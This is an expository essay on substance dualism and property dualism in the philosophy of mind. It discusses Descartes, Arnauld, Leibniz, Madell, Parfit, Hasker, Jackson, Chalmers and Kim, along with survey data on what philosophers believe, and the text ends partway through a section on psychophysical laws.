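# Property Dualism and Substance Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind

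## What the two dualisms claim

Dualism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that mind and body are both real and fundamentally different in kind. Philosophers usually come to it as an answer to the mind-body problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) splits into an ontological question and a causal one. The ontological question is whether a mind is a brain, something a brain does, or something further. The causal question is whether mind and body act on each other, and if so, how. A person can answer one and stay undecided on the other, so there are many possible positions.

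When someone touches a hot stove, nerve endings in the skin fire and send signals up the arm to the spinal cord and brain. A spinal reflex jerks the hand back, and this can begin before the person feels anything. Nerve cells in the brain fire, the person feels a burning pain, and they keep the hand away from the stove and look for cold water. Philosophers on all sides of the debate accept this sequence, but they disagree about what the pain is and whether it helps cause the behavior that follows it.

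Phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience, is what it is like to be in a conscious state. The burning is one example, and *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (Mørch, 2023) gives another, seeing red. The person at the stove also believes that the burner is on and wants to get away from it, and beliefs and desires raise problems of their own. But most of the recent argument concerns experience, and a present-day dualist may well concede that everything else in the mind is physical.

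For most of the subject's history, dualism meant a dualism of things. Plato, Augustine and Descartes all took the mind or soul to be a non-physical thing, and this was still the "official doctrine" when Gilbert Ryle attacked it under that name in 1949. Within a couple of decades, physicalism had replaced it. Physicalists, formerly called materialists, hold that everything concrete, including minds, is physical or nothing over and above the physical. Then, between 1982 and 2005, Frank Jackson, David Chalmers and Jaegwon Kim each defended a more modest dualism of properties. Other alternatives are idealism, which holds that matter is fundamentally mental, and panpsychism, which holds that the things physics describes are fundamentally mental, wholly or in part.

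Substance dualism is the view that minds are non-physical substances, distinct from bodies. If it is true, when someone burns a hand on a stove, the pain is felt by a mind that is a separate thing from the burned body. Property dualism is the view that some mental properties are non-physical and fundamental, though what has them need not be a non-physical substance. If that is true, there may be only one thing at the stove, a living human body with a mass, a temperature and a pattern of nerve activity. That body also feels pain, and its pain is a further fact over and above its physical properties.

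### What "physical" means

Both definitions depend on the word "physical", which is itself hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) sets out two approaches. The first counts a property as physical if it is the sort that physical theory describes, such as mass. The second counts a property as physical if it is the sort that rocks, planets and their constituents have.

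The theory-based approach faces a dilemma that the philosopher Carl Hempel posed. If "physical" means "found in today's physics", physicalism is almost certainly false, because today's physics is incomplete. If it means "found in some final physics", physicalism may be trivial, because nobody knows what that theory will contain, and it might even include mental items.

Dualists have reason to take that last possibility seriously. Zimmerman (2005), in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, reports a remark by Robert Adams and Richard Swinburne that if experiences are fundamental, we should expect particular pains and smells to figure in some of the most basic laws of nature. Those laws might well be called physics, but no physicalist would think that this vindicated physicalism. The usual solution is to stipulate that physical properties are those of present physics and its recognizable successors,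 plus whatever consists wholly of them, provided that nothing mental is among the basic ingredients.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this stipulation rules out by definition a world whose fundamental properties are both mental and physical, and such a world, however far-fetched, does not seem impossible. The stipulation still works well enough for the debate between physicalists and the two kinds of dualist, because they themselves take their disagreement to be about whether experience is one of the basic ingredients of the world.

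### Three senses of "substance"

In everyday English, a "substance" is a kind of stuff. Philosophers have used the word in at least three other senses, and much confusion about substance dualism comes from failing to distinguish them.

Descartes gave the best-known definition of substance in his *Principles of Philosophy* of 1644. The translation in *Selections from the Principles of Philosophy* describes a substance as a thing that exists so as to "stand in need of nothing beyond itself in order to its existence". He added that, strictly, only God meets that standard, so a created substance is a thing that needs nothing except God's support. By this definition, a mind is a substance if it could exist without a body, whereas a dent in a piece of metal is not a substance because it can't exist without the metal.

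"Substance" can also mean a unified thing that persists through change, as a person seems to persist from age seven to seventy. David Hume, and long before him the Buddhist Abhidharma school, held that what we take for a lasting self is instead a bundle of successive, fleeting events. In another usage, which philosophers associate with John Locke, a substance is an underlying bearer of properties that has no character of its own and combines with properties to make up an object.

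Critics sometimes reject substance dualism because they find it absurd that properties could belong to a bare bearer, a thing with no character of its own. This criticism probably doesn't apply to Descartes. *Descartes's Substance Dualism and His Independence Conception of Substance* (Rodriguez-Pereyra 2008) documents that he described a substance as the subject in which properties reside. But he also held that every substance has one principal attribute that makes up its whole nature, which is thought for the mind and extension in space for the body. Rodriguez-Pereyra argues that, for Descartes, a substance and its principal attribute are the same entity, so nothing would be left to bear properties if a mind's thought were taken away.

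The other two senses matter more, because some people have held that the mind is a substance in one sense but not the other. Plato, Augustine and Descartes thought it was a substance in both senses, a single lasting thing that could exist without a body. Martine Nida-Rümelin defends a non-physical subject of experience that is unified but cannot exist independently. The same subject that felt a burn on Monday remembers it on Tuesday. She calls her position "subject-body dualism" to avoid the ambiguity of "substance". Many Buddhist philosophers leaned the opposite way, accepting survival without a body but denying any lasting self. The fleeting mental events they described might qualify as independent of the body, but they do not form a unified, persisting thing. Whether either view is "substance dualism" depends on which sense of "substance" is meant.

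### Property dualism and its near neighbor

Substance dualism implies that mental and material properties are different. Rodriguez-Pereyra defines it as the thesis that whatever has mental properties lacks material ones, and whatever has material properties lacks mental ones. If being in pain were the same property as some material property, a mind in pain would have a material property, which the thesis rules out. But a difference between mental and material properties does not imply substance dualism, because one thing can have two different properties, as a tomato is both red and round.

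A difference between properties is not enough, though, for a dualism worth arguing about. Something is water if and only if it is H2O, so a chemist could replace the word "water" with "H2O" throughout a description and lose nothing. No description in physics or chemistry could replace "hurricane" in the same way. A storm counts as a hurricane because of what it does, and no two hurricanes share the same arrangement of air and water. Philosophers call such kinds multiply realizable, yet nobody supposes that a hurricane is anything over and above moving air and water.

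Many philosophers, including Donald Davidson, have held some form of nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental descriptions cannot be translated into physical ones although everything described is physical. On this view, "pain" works like "hurricane". Creatures with very different nervous systems might all be in pain, so no single neural description could replace the word, but each particular pain is still a physical event. Some writers call this view "property dualism" too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "predicate dualism" instead, because it posits two kinds of word but only one kind of reality.

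Zimmerman offers a way to distinguish property dualism from neighboring views. He imagines a god who surveys every possible world and lists, in complete microphysical detail, each arrangement of matter that would amount to a gale-force wind. The list may be infinitely long. Joining its entries with "or" gives a complex but purely physical property that is present in all and only the possible cases of gale-force wind. The god could do the same for the liver's production of bile. Property dualists claim that it could not do the same for pain, because no such list, however long, would pick out all and only the possible things that are in pain.

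Uwe Meixner thinks nonreductive physicalism is closer to property dualism than physicalists like to believe. His *Dualism* defines weak property dualism as the view that some mental properties are non-physical, and strong property dualism as the view that all of them are. A nonreductive physicalist who denies that mental properties are physical is therefore a weak property dualist. Insisting that every particular thing is physical doesn't help, because most property dualists agree. Meixner is right about that, but the nonreductive physicalist can reply that pain may be physical in the broader sense in which bile production is, even if the vocabulary of physics doesn't include it. Only a physicalist who denies that mental properties are physical even in this broader sense is a property dualist.

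Property dualists need not deny that there are souls. Chalmers has explained that he uses the term to commit himself to non-physical properties while leaving open whether there are non-physical substances. According to Cucu's (2024) review of Ralph Weir's book *The Mind-Body Problem and Metaphysics*, Weir argues that anyone persuaded by the main argument for non-physical properties should also accept non-physical substances. The table gives property dualism in its usual form, without non-physical substances.

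| View | Things present at the stove | Basic properties present | What the burning pain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance dualism | A living body and a non-physical mind | Physical ones in the body, mental ones in the mind | A state of the non-physical mind |
| Property dualism (usual form) | A living body | Physical and mental ones, both in the body | A non-physical property of the person or brain |
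| Reductive physicalism | A living body | Physical ones only | A physical state, such as a pattern of firing nerve cells |
| Nonreductive physicalism | A living body | Physical ones only | Nothing over and above physical events, though no physical description translates "pain" |

### Supervenience and two kinds of necessity

Kim showed that the god's list is equivalent to a tidier idea, supervenience. David Lewis explained it with a picture printed in dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, so two pictures can't differ in symmetry without differing in a dot somewhere. The symmetry therefore supervenes on the dots. Likewise, the mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Where that holds, one can make the god's list by collecting the full physical description of every possible creature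 in pain.

The claim depends on how strong a sense of "can" is meant. Suppose a particle-for-particle copy of the first person touches an identical stove. Must she feel the same burning?

"Must" can express natural necessity, which covers whatever holds in every situation that obeys the actual laws of nature. In this sense, a dropped stone must fall. Metaphysical necessity is stricter and covers only what could not have been otherwise even if the laws had been different. For example, a red thing must be colored under any laws.

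A property dualist normally grants that the copy must feel the burning as a matter of natural necessity. Property dualists typically posit psychophysical laws, basic laws of nature that specify which physical states go with which experiences, and the same laws apply to both people. But the property dualist denies that the match is metaphysically necessary. Had the psychophysical laws been different, the same nerve cells could have fired with a different feeling, or with none, in which case the copy would be what philosophers call a zombie. The physicalist replies that this is no more possible than two pictures with the same dots and different symmetry. The stove example alone cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same burning in every case that anyone could observe.

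Zimmerman gives a shorter argument that substance dualism also conflicts with supervenience. Souls lack the properties studied in physics, so no two souls can differ physically, but they differ mentally because different people think different things.

Supervenience is not enough for physicalism, though for years many philosophers treated them as the same thing. One thing can supervene on another and yet be quite different in nature. Kit Fine's example is Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. The set exists in any world where Socrates does, but a set is nothing like a man. A philosopher could likewise hold that experience is distinct from everything physical, yet necessitated by the physical in the strict metaphysical sense. This view is called necessitation dualism. It violates a principle that goes back to Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things,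 but that principle is controversial. So if metaphysical supervenience fails, physicalism is false, but someone who accepts it may be either a physicalist or a necessitation dualist.

### Which way the causes run

So far all of this concerns what the pain is. The causal question has three standard dualist answers.

Interactionists hold that mind and body each cause changes in the other. The firing nerve cells cause the burning sensation, and the sensation helps to cause the lunge for the cold tap. Most people believe this before they study any philosophy. Epiphenomenalists agree that brain states cause experiences but deny that experiences cause anything physical. On their view, the nerve cells produce both the pain and the lunge, and the pain does not contribute to the lunge. The biologist Thomas Huxley popularized the view in the nineteenth century, partly because of his observations of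 reflexes in frogs. Parallelists hold that neither mind nor body affects the other. Pain and nerve activity keep step like two well-made clocks, and since that would otherwise be an astonishing coincidence, parallelists have tended to explain it by appealing to God. Leibniz thought that God had arranged the harmony in advance. His older contemporary Malebranche, who also denied that mind and body naturally act on each other, thought that God intervened on every occasion.

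Neither substance dualism nor property dualism requires any one of these answers. Descartes was a substance dualist and an interactionist. The Samkhya and Yoga schools of classical India also believed in souls, but they took the soul to be pure awareness with no effect on the natural world, which puts them near epiphenomenalism. Jackson, in 1982, was a property dualist and an epiphenomenalist. A property dualist can also be an interactionist, by holding that the feeling of pain, though a property of the brain, affects which muscles contract. Even parallelism is logically open to the property dualist, who could hold that a single body has two sets of properties that match without affecting each other.

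### What philosophers believe

The best figures on the popularity of these views come from *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), which reports an online survey from October and November 2020. Chalmers himself defends property dualism. The survey invited 7,685 philosophers, most from departments in English-speaking countries and the rest from elsewhere but publishing in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the results on consciousness, 22% accept or lean toward dualism, 51% physicalism, and 8% panpsychism.

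The middle number combines three answers, because physicalism was not one of the options. The question read "Consciousness: dualism, eliminativism, functionalism, identity theory, or panpsychism?" In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, functionalism, on which a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, has 33.0%. The identity theory, on which experiences are brain states, has 13.3%, and eliminativism, which denies that experience as people ordinarily conceive it exists, has 4.5%. These add up to 51%, but the sum may count some people twice, since respondents could endorse more than one answer. Leaving out everyone who chose several gives about 45%. The share that accepted at least one of the three lies between these two figures. Bourget and Chalmers report that about 23% endorsed none of the five listed views and gave some other answer.

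According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, the consciousness question was one of 60 additional questions, each of which went to a random sixth of the participants, though others could choose to answer it. Most of the 1,020 people behind the percentages therefore volunteered twice, first for the survey and then for this question. A more general question, "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?", went to everyone. Among 1,733 respondents, 52% favored physicalism and 32% non-physicalism. These results are close enough to those for the narrower question to support the rough picture of a physicalist majority or near-majority and a large dissenting minority. Neither question separated property dualists from substance dualists, so the 22% cannot be divided between them.

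There seems to have been no later PhilPapers survey. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) reports a study in which researchers asked laypeople the same questions about consciousness and digestion. Participants generally considered digestion physical, but their judgments about consciousness were mixed. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more inclined to call consciousness non-physical.

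## Substance dualism and its case for a non-physical mind

People believed in souls long before anyone argued for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Epic of Gilgamesh and ancient Egyptian funerary texts contain versions of the idea that a self outlives the body. Plato gave some of the earliest surviving arguments. He argued, for example, that people know things they could not have learned in this life, so their souls must have existed before it. Later Western philosophers who thought the mind immaterial mostly based their case on the intellect, but Descartes based his on consciousness, in which he included sensations such as pain. He also helped to invent the mechanical picture of nature, in which a living body is a machine. The contrast between that machine and a conscious mind has shaped the debate ever since.

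Defenders of substance dualism start from the first-person perspective. Someone who attends to their own mind finds pains and thoughts, which do not seem physical at all, unlike the grey tissue and electrical activity found by examining a brain. Lycan (2009), a physicalist for forty years, concedes this in *Giving Dualism its Due*. He thinks the arguments for dualism and for physicalism both fail, and that the standard objections to dualism shouldn't much impress anyone who already believes in a Cartesian mind. Much therefore depends on whether there is a positive reason to believe in one.

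### Descartes's argument from disembodiment

Descartes, in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), begins by doubting whatever he can. A powerful deceiver might be feeding him illusions, so he may have no body and there may be no physical world. But he cannot doubt that he exists, because a deceiver must have someone to deceive. Six centuries earlier, Avicenna had similarly imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air, with no sensations, but still knows that he exists.

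It does not follow that Descartes is not a body. A child can be certain that someone in a red suit is at the door and doubt that her uncle is there, even if the man in the suit is her uncle. Descartes saw this difficulty and held back his proof until the sixth and last Meditation, by which point he thought he had shown that God exists. The proof runs roughly as follows.

1. I can clearly and distinctly conceive of myself existing as a thinking thing, without a body.
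2. God could bring about anything that I can clearly and distinctly conceive.
3. So I could exist without my body.
4. Nothing can exist without itself, so if I were my body, I could not exist without it.
5. So I am not my body.

Descartes adds that it does not matter what power would separate mind and body, so his argument relies less on God than it may seem. Swinburne's modern version leaves God out. It is easy to imagine surviving the sudden destruction of all the matter in one's body, and Swinburne takes the absence of contradiction in this story as strong evidence that it could happen. No body could survive this, so he concludes that a person is not a body. Many critics reject the inference from what we can conceive to what is possible, which the zombie argument also relies on.

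Antoine Arnauld, a French theologian who read the *Meditations* before publication, thought that a clear conception of a thing might leave out part of its essence. In his exchange with Descartes, in *Objections III and IV, and Replies*, he used the example of a triangle inscribed in a semicircle, with the diameter as its longest side. Someone may know for certain that this triangle is right-angled and yet doubt Pythagoras's theorem, or even deny it because of some fallacy. By Descartes's reasoning, this person could conclude that God might make a right-angled triangle for which the theorem is false, which is absurd. Arnauld suggested that he might similarly know clearly that he thinks but fail to notice that he is also, by his nature, an extended thing. He added that geometers conceive of a line as length without breadth, although no length exists without breadth.

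Descartes replied that Arnauld wanted "adequate" knowledge of the mind, which would include every property it has, and only God can be sure of having that. The proof needs only "complete" knowledge, which means understanding the mind well enough to see that it could exist by itself as a thing. The Pythagorean ratio isn't a thing, and nobody can understand a line as a complete thing without giving it breadth and depth. Someone can think of the triangle without thinking of the ratio, but nobody who understands the triangle distinctly can deny that it has the ratio. By contrast, Descartes said, we can understand the mind perfectly well while denying that it has any attribute of a body.

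The distinction between overlooking something and being able to deny it is the best part of Descartes's reply to Arnauld, but it doesn't remove the worry. Arnauld's confused geometer also believes he can deny the ratio. Descartes can answer that the geometer doesn't grasp the triangle distinctly. But then we need some way to tell that we grasp the mind better than he grasps the triangle, and introspection alone doesn't provide one.

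Zimmerman gives a different objection. Many people find it as easy to conceive of themselves as wholly material, as a living organism or a brain, as to conceive of themselves disembodied. If I could be a brain, then it is possible that I am something that could never exist without a body, since a brain could not survive the loss of all its matter. On a widely accepted principle, anything that is possibly impossible is impossible. So disembodiment and being wholly material cannot both be possible for me, and if I conceive of them equally well, the evidence cancels out. A dualist may answer that disembodiment is easier to conceive clearly, but would then have to explain why such clarity is a sign of truth.

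### The unity of consciousness

The *Meditations* also contain an argument from divisibility, which does not require anyone to imagine losing a body. Descartes says that every body is divisible, but that he can find no parts in his mind. If he lost a foot, his mind would lose nothing. Willing and perceiving are not parts of it either, because the same whole mind does both. He thought this argument alone would be enough to show that mind and body are different.

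In Zimmerman's example, a book falls on a woman's foot. She sees it fall, hears the thud and feels a pain in her toe, and she knows immediately that a single subject had all three experiences. If three people had each had one of these experiences, none of them could have compared the sight with the sound. Packing the three people closely together would not help. As the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano remarked, a blind man and a deaf man cannot compare colors with sounds by working together.

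Leibniz had used the same idea against physicalism. He asked readers to imagine walking around inside a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. They would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* reconstructs the argument behind the image. A perception represents many things in one subject, so the subject must be truly one. Matter is endlessly divisible and therefore never truly one, so it cannot perceive.

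William Hasker revived the argument in *Concerning the Unity of Consciousness* (1995), where he called it a serious and perhaps insuperable obstacle to physicalism. Spackman (2013) writes in *Consciousness and the Prospects for Substance Dualism* that Hasker starts from the visual field. A single subject experiences all the elements of the field at once, so that subject must be functioning as a whole. But a brain is a collection of parts, so whatever it does must be the work of a system of parts. Hasker concludes that the subject is not the brain.

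The central question is whether a system of parts can have an experience as a whole. An army can surround a city although no single soldier can, but the soldiers' positions fully explain this. Hasker thinks seeing can't be explained in a similar way, because if each nerve cell registered one patch of a scene, there would still be nobody who saw the whole scene. A physicalist can reply that the brain brings the information together and uses all of it in one process, as a computer can match a film to its soundtrack without containing any partless component. Hasker will object that matching is not experiencing. That may be so, but it would be equally true of a machine with no parts, so the difficulty is now how matter could give rise to experience at all, rather than how experience could be unified.

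The step from a unified subject to one without parts is also open to doubt. E. J. Lowe, himself a substance dualist, complained that arguments of this type assume that the self has no parts. Brentano believed in a simple soul, but he saw that the unity of consciousness is also compatible with an extended thing that has each of its mental properties as a whole, "spread equally" over its parts. Split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, raise doubts about whether consciousness is always unified.

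Even a partless subject might be physical. Descartes and Leibniz could ignore this possibility because they thought that everything in space is divisible, but physicists now treat electrons as having no parts. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm took seriously the idea that a person might be a tiny particle somewhere in the brain. Hardly anyone believes this, and no particle is a promising candidate, but the possibility shows that the argument needs a further premise. Leibniz reached a different conclusion from Descartes. He reasoned that if matter is never truly a single thing, there are no material substances, and the world consists entirely of simple, soul-like substances.

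### Could someone else have been partly me?

Geoffrey Madell's 1981 argument concerns how a person might have begun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it by starting with a wooden table. The table presumably could not have been made of ice, since an ice table would have been a different one. Most people would say that it could have been made with different wood for one plank in twenty. In between are cases, perhaps with three quarters of the same wood, where the answer isn't obvious. Once we know how much of the wood is the same, there is nothing more to find out, and we can call it the same table or not as we please.

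Human bodies are like tables in this respect. Jones grew from a particular egg and a particular sperm cell. If one molecule in that sperm cell had been different, the resulting body would surely still have been Jones's. But as the number of changed molecules increases, we eventually reach a case where there is no fact about whether it is the same body, only facts about how much of the original material is present. We can call the person who would have grown from that altered cell Jones2.

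Jones asks, "If that had happened, would I have existed?" He might answer that he would have existed in part. That answer makes sense for his body, but it is hard to make sense of for his experience. Jones2's mental life might have been exactly or only somewhat like his. But suppose that the two lives match in every detail and that Jones2 would have been 85% Jones. Which 85% of the experiences would have been Jones's? It is no better to say that Jones would have had all of them, but only to a degree of 85%. As Madell puts it, any conscious state I can imagine "either is or is not mine."

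Jones might say instead that there is no fact of the matter. The encyclopedia replies that he can easily think of cases where there is one. Suppose he learns that the fertilized egg he came from split in two, and that the other half soon died. He may feel guilty relief that his half survived, because otherwise he would never have existed, even if his twin had lived a very similar life. The encyclopedia asks at what point there stops being a fact of the matter, if there is one about the twin.

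The remaining answer is that Jones either would or would not have existed, even if he can never know which. Anything with parts can share some of them with something else, so in some cases there will be no definite answer to whether the two are the same thing. If there is always a definite answer for Jones, he has no parts. His body has many parts, so he is not his body, and Madell's defenders conclude that he is immaterial.

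David Hume and Derek Parfit offer a way to defend the view that there is no fact. Neither was responding to Madell, and both were mainly concerned with identity through time, but their arguments apply here too. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume compared a mind to a ship that carpenters repair until most of the planks are new. We call it the same ship because the changes are gradual and it still serves the same purpose. He thought we call a mind the same for similar reasons. Since the relations between its perceptions come in degrees, he concluded that disputes about the hard cases are disputes about words.

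In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a series of operations on himself. In the first, surgeons replace a few of his cells, and in the last they replace all of them, producing someone exactly like Greta Garbo. He would survive the first operation but not the last. It is hard to believe that a single cell somewhere in the middle makes the difference between Parfit's life and his death. He concludes that in the middle cases "Would it be me?" is an empty question, because once we knew exactly how much of his body and psychology remained, there would be nothing else to know. Most people feel there must be an answer, and Parfit thinks this feeling is natural but mistaken.

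Parfit's reply seems stronger to me. The twin case shows only that there are clear cases, which is true of vague matters generally. A man with no hair is clearly bald, although no exact number of hairs marks the start of baldness. The rival view also has the awkward implication that either one molecule could determine whether Jones exists or his existence has nothing to do with the molecules. Parfit's view has a difficulty too, since it is very hard to imagine, from the inside, a situation in which it is indeterminate whether one exists. Zimmerman discusses related arguments from the blurry boundaries of bodies. He thinks that by themselves they support only what George Graham calls "ontic ignorance", the admission that I do not know what kind of thing I am.

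### What Descartes said about the brain

Descartes thought that his mind could exist without his body, but he did not think that it was merely housed in it. If it were, he says in the *Meditations*, he would notice an injury by looking, as a pilot notices damage to his ship, but instead he feels pain. Hunger and thirst are likewise confused sensations rather than clear knowledge that the body needs food or water, and he took such sensations as evidence that mind and body make up a single whole. Dika, in *The mind is not separate from the body*, argues that this union was, for Descartes, a basic fact of experience that we cannot derive from anything else. That may be why he never explained what the union consists in, though Elisabeth of Bohemia pressed him on how mind and body could interact.

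Descartes explained the physical mechanism in much more detail, comparing a nerve to a taut cord. An injury to the foot pulls one end, the other end moves part of the brain, and that movement causes the mind to feel a pain as if in the foot. A pull halfway along the cord would produce the same movement and therefore the same pain. This also explains why people who have lost a leg sometimes feel pain in it, which had puzzled him earlier in the book. Descartes added that God could have paired the same movement with a different sensation, but that pain best protects the body.

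In *Passions of the Soul* (1649), Descartes holds that the soul is joined to the whole body but acts most directly through the pineal gland, a tiny organ near the center of the brain. He chose this gland because the other parts of the brain come in pairs. Since we see one object with two eyes, he reasoned, the two images must merge somewhere before they reach the soul, and the gland was the only single organ he could find in a suitable position. He also believed that the gland moved easily and that a fine vapor, which physicians called "animal spirits", flowed around it and through the nerves. The soul could tilt the gland to direct the vapor into different muscles, and the vapor could tilt the gland in turn and so affect the soul.

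Some of Descartes's account of the pineal gland was wrong even by the standards of his time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes and the Pineal Gland* notes that the gland does not hang inside the brain's cavities, as the Roman physician Galen had known, and that a sixteenth-century anatomist had already found that those cavities are full of fluid. The gland is now known for producing the hormone melatonin, and surgeons can remove it without apparently breaking the connection between mind and body. These findings refute Descartes's account of where the mind acts on the brain, so his followers need another one, but they don't show that there is no non-physical mind.

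### Dreamless sleep

Descartes's view that the mind's whole essence is to think creates a separate problem. He counted every conscious state as thinking, and nothing can exist without its essence, so a mind that stopped being conscious would stop existing. Yet people seem to lose consciousness completely in dreamless sleep and under general anesthesia, and nobody supposes that they wake with a new mind. According to the New World Encyclopedia's *Antoine Arnauld*, Arnauld raised a similar difficulty by arguing that a child in the womb is surely not yet aware of having the power to think.

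Descartes answered that the mind never stops thinking, and that we forget our thoughts in deep sleep because the brain keeps no traces of them. This is consistent, and people do forget most of their dreams, but the main reason to believe that we think throughout sleep is that the theory requires it. Locke made fun of the idea. He also argued that if a sleeping man's soul had thoughts and pleasures that the waking man knew nothing about, the two would be different persons.

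Leibniz, in *Monadology* (1714), proposed a better solution. He distinguished perception from consciousness and said that the Cartesians had gone badly wrong by ignoring perceptions of which we are not aware. On his view, a sleeping mind can go on perceiving unconsciously. A dualist could also say that the mind is whatever has the capacity for consciousness, and that it keeps this capacity while asleep. On either proposal, the mind continues to exist during sleep, but consciousness is no longer its essence. A dualist who appeals to a capacity therefore loses Descartes's account of what a mind is. They have said only what a mind can do, and must still explain what the sleeping mind is like in itself.

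### Later versions

Few substance dualists today think the mind is as independent of the brain as Descartes did. The table compares his view with five others, including Thomas Aquinas's much older one.

| Version | Role of the brain or body | Existence without a body |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes | Exchanges effects with the mind, chiefly through the pineal gland | Possible |
| Swinburne | Enables the soul to function | Possible for the soul |
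| Hasker | Generates the mind and normally sustains it | Possible only if something else sustained the mind |
| Lowe | Shares many of its attributes with the person | Left open |
| Nida-Rümelin | The subject cannot exist independently | Not possible |
| Aquinas | The soul is the form that makes the body human | Possible for the soul, disputed for the person |

Swinburne stays closest to Descartes. He has compared the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket. The bulb shines only if the socket is working, but it still exists when the light goes out. The comparison fits the facts about sleep and brain damage. Swinburne also says that a living person consists of a soul and a body, and Zimmerman reports the philosopher Eric Olson's objection to this. If my soul does the thinking and I am the combination of soul and body, then I think only in the sense that a part of me does. If the soul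 and I both think, there are two thinkers, and neither can tell which one it is.

On Hasker's view, the soul arises within nature. Once a nervous system is complex enough, it produces what Closer To Truth's *Hasker's Unified Experience* describes as a single "field of consciousness", which then acts back on the brain. Because the brain produces the mind, we should expect damage to one to affect the other. Hasker also places the mind in space, which may weaken his own argument from unity, since a field that fills part of a brain would seem to have a left half and a right half. He could borrow an old reply from Samuel Clarke and Hermann Lotze, who held that a soul can be spread out in space without having parts, though it is hard to say what that means. Dilley (2003), in *A Critique of Emergent Dualism*, objects that a self with spatial extent and energy loses the traditional grounds for separating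 mind from body, and that the view allows for multiple selves.

Lowe did not rely on disembodiment. He doubted that we can know whether it is possible, since there may be some obstacle we have not thought of. Spackman sets out Lowe's alternative argument. If surgeons gradually replaced all my nerve cells with electronic circuits, and then the rest of my body with artificial parts, I could plausibly survive, but my biological body could not, so I am not that body. This reasoning shows that a person is not identical with a particular organism, which many physicalists would accept, but it does not show that a person is non-physical. A statue and the bronze it is made from also differ in what they can survive, since hammering the statue flat destroys it but leaves the bronze, and no one thinks that statues are non-physical.

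Nida-Rümelin's argument is closer to Madell's. She imagines a person dividing into two people who are equally like the original. It seems to make a real difference whether I would wake up as the one on the left or the one on the right, even though no physical or psychological fact settles which I would be. She concludes that a subject of experience is distinct from its body. Parfit would say that the question of which one I would be is empty too, so her argument depends on the same intuition as Madell's.

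Aquinas fits least well into the modern scheme. He took from Aristotle the idea that a living thing's soul is its form, which makes its matter into that kind of living thing. In this life, the whole human being thinks, not the soul alone. Aristotle concluded that forms cannot exist apart from matter, but Aquinas held that the human soul survives death and can think without a body. He was less sure that the person survives too, and wrote that "my soul is not me." He also called the soul an incomplete substance and held that the human body depends on the soul to exist, which is nearly the reverse of Hasker's view that the brain produces the mind.

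## Property dualism and the laws linking brain to experience

A property dualist does not need to posit a place where mind and body interact, such as the pineal gland, or explain what the mind is like in dreamless sleep. In the usual form of the view, the only thing physics leaves out about the person at the stove is the burning feeling. This has appealed to philosophers who want to keep the rest of the scientific picture of the world. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) describes himself as a physicalist by temperament, with no strong religious leanings, who reluctantly gave up physicalism after hoping for years that it could explain experience.

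### Jackson, Chalmers and Kim

Jackson, Chalmers and Kim wrote the classic defenses of property dualism, and each adopted it for a different reason. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), Jackson called himself a "qualia freak", where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience. He thought that someone could tell him everything physical about a living brain, including what each of its states does, and still leave out the hurtfulness of pain and the smell of a rose. His famous example was Mary, a scientist in a black-and-white room who learns all the physical facts about color vision, although he later decided that the argument based on it fails. Jackson thought that people resisted qualia mainly because they assumed that qualia would have to act on the brain, which is hard to defend "without sounding like someone who believes in fairies." He therefore held that qualia have no physical effects.

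Chalmers reasoned from the possibility of zombies. If they could exist, the physical facts alone do not settle who has experience. He also offered a diagnosis of why physical explanation fails here when it succeeds nearly everywhere else. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, points out that to explain the gene, biologists had to find what stores and transmits hereditary information. Once they had found that DNA does this, it made no sense to ask why DNA is also a gene. A complete account of how the brain detects a burn, moves the hand and produces the word "ouch" would still leave us wondering why any of this hurts. (Chalmers has since said that he prefers substance dualism to property dualism.)

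A worry about causation led Kim to the view. Melnyk sets out the reasoning in *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, a review of Kim's book of the same name. Kim thinks that a mental property can cause something only if we can define it by its causal role and then find the physical states that fill that role. He believes that beliefs and desires pass this test, because it would be incoherent to deny beliefs to a system that worked and behaved exactly as we do. He thinks feelings fail it, because we can conceive of itches having the causal role of pains, or of two people whose color experiences are swapped although they sort and name colors identically. Kim calls qualia the "mental residue" that physicalism cannot accommodate.

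According to Princeton University Press's summary of *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim holds that even the similarities and differences between qualia are reducible in principle, because they show up in behavior. A driver at a traffic light, for example, only has to tell red from green, whatever each color is like in itself. Kim leaves only this intrinsic quality outside physics, so he thinks physicalism is false but very nearly true. Chalmers leaves more out, since he thinks a physical duplicate of a person could lack experience altogether. Kim rejects such "zombies" as incoherent.

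Melnyk finds a gap in Kim's argument. If we can conceive of an itch playing the role of pain, then our concept of pain does not define pain by that role. But investigation might still reveal that pain is whatever plays the role, just as chemists discovered what water is without deriving it from the concept of water. Kim needs a reason to rule this out, so he faces much the same dispute as Jackson and Chalmers about what we can learn from our concepts.

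### Adding laws to physics

Anyone who accepts that experience depends on the brain can start listing which brain states go with which feelings. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, quotes William James's remark that we can only "write down empirically" how thoughts accompany the brain's workings, with no glimmer of an explanation. Chalmers answers that a certain kind of nerve activity comes with pain and not an itch because laws of nature connect brain states to experiences, and that some of these laws are as basic as anything in physics.

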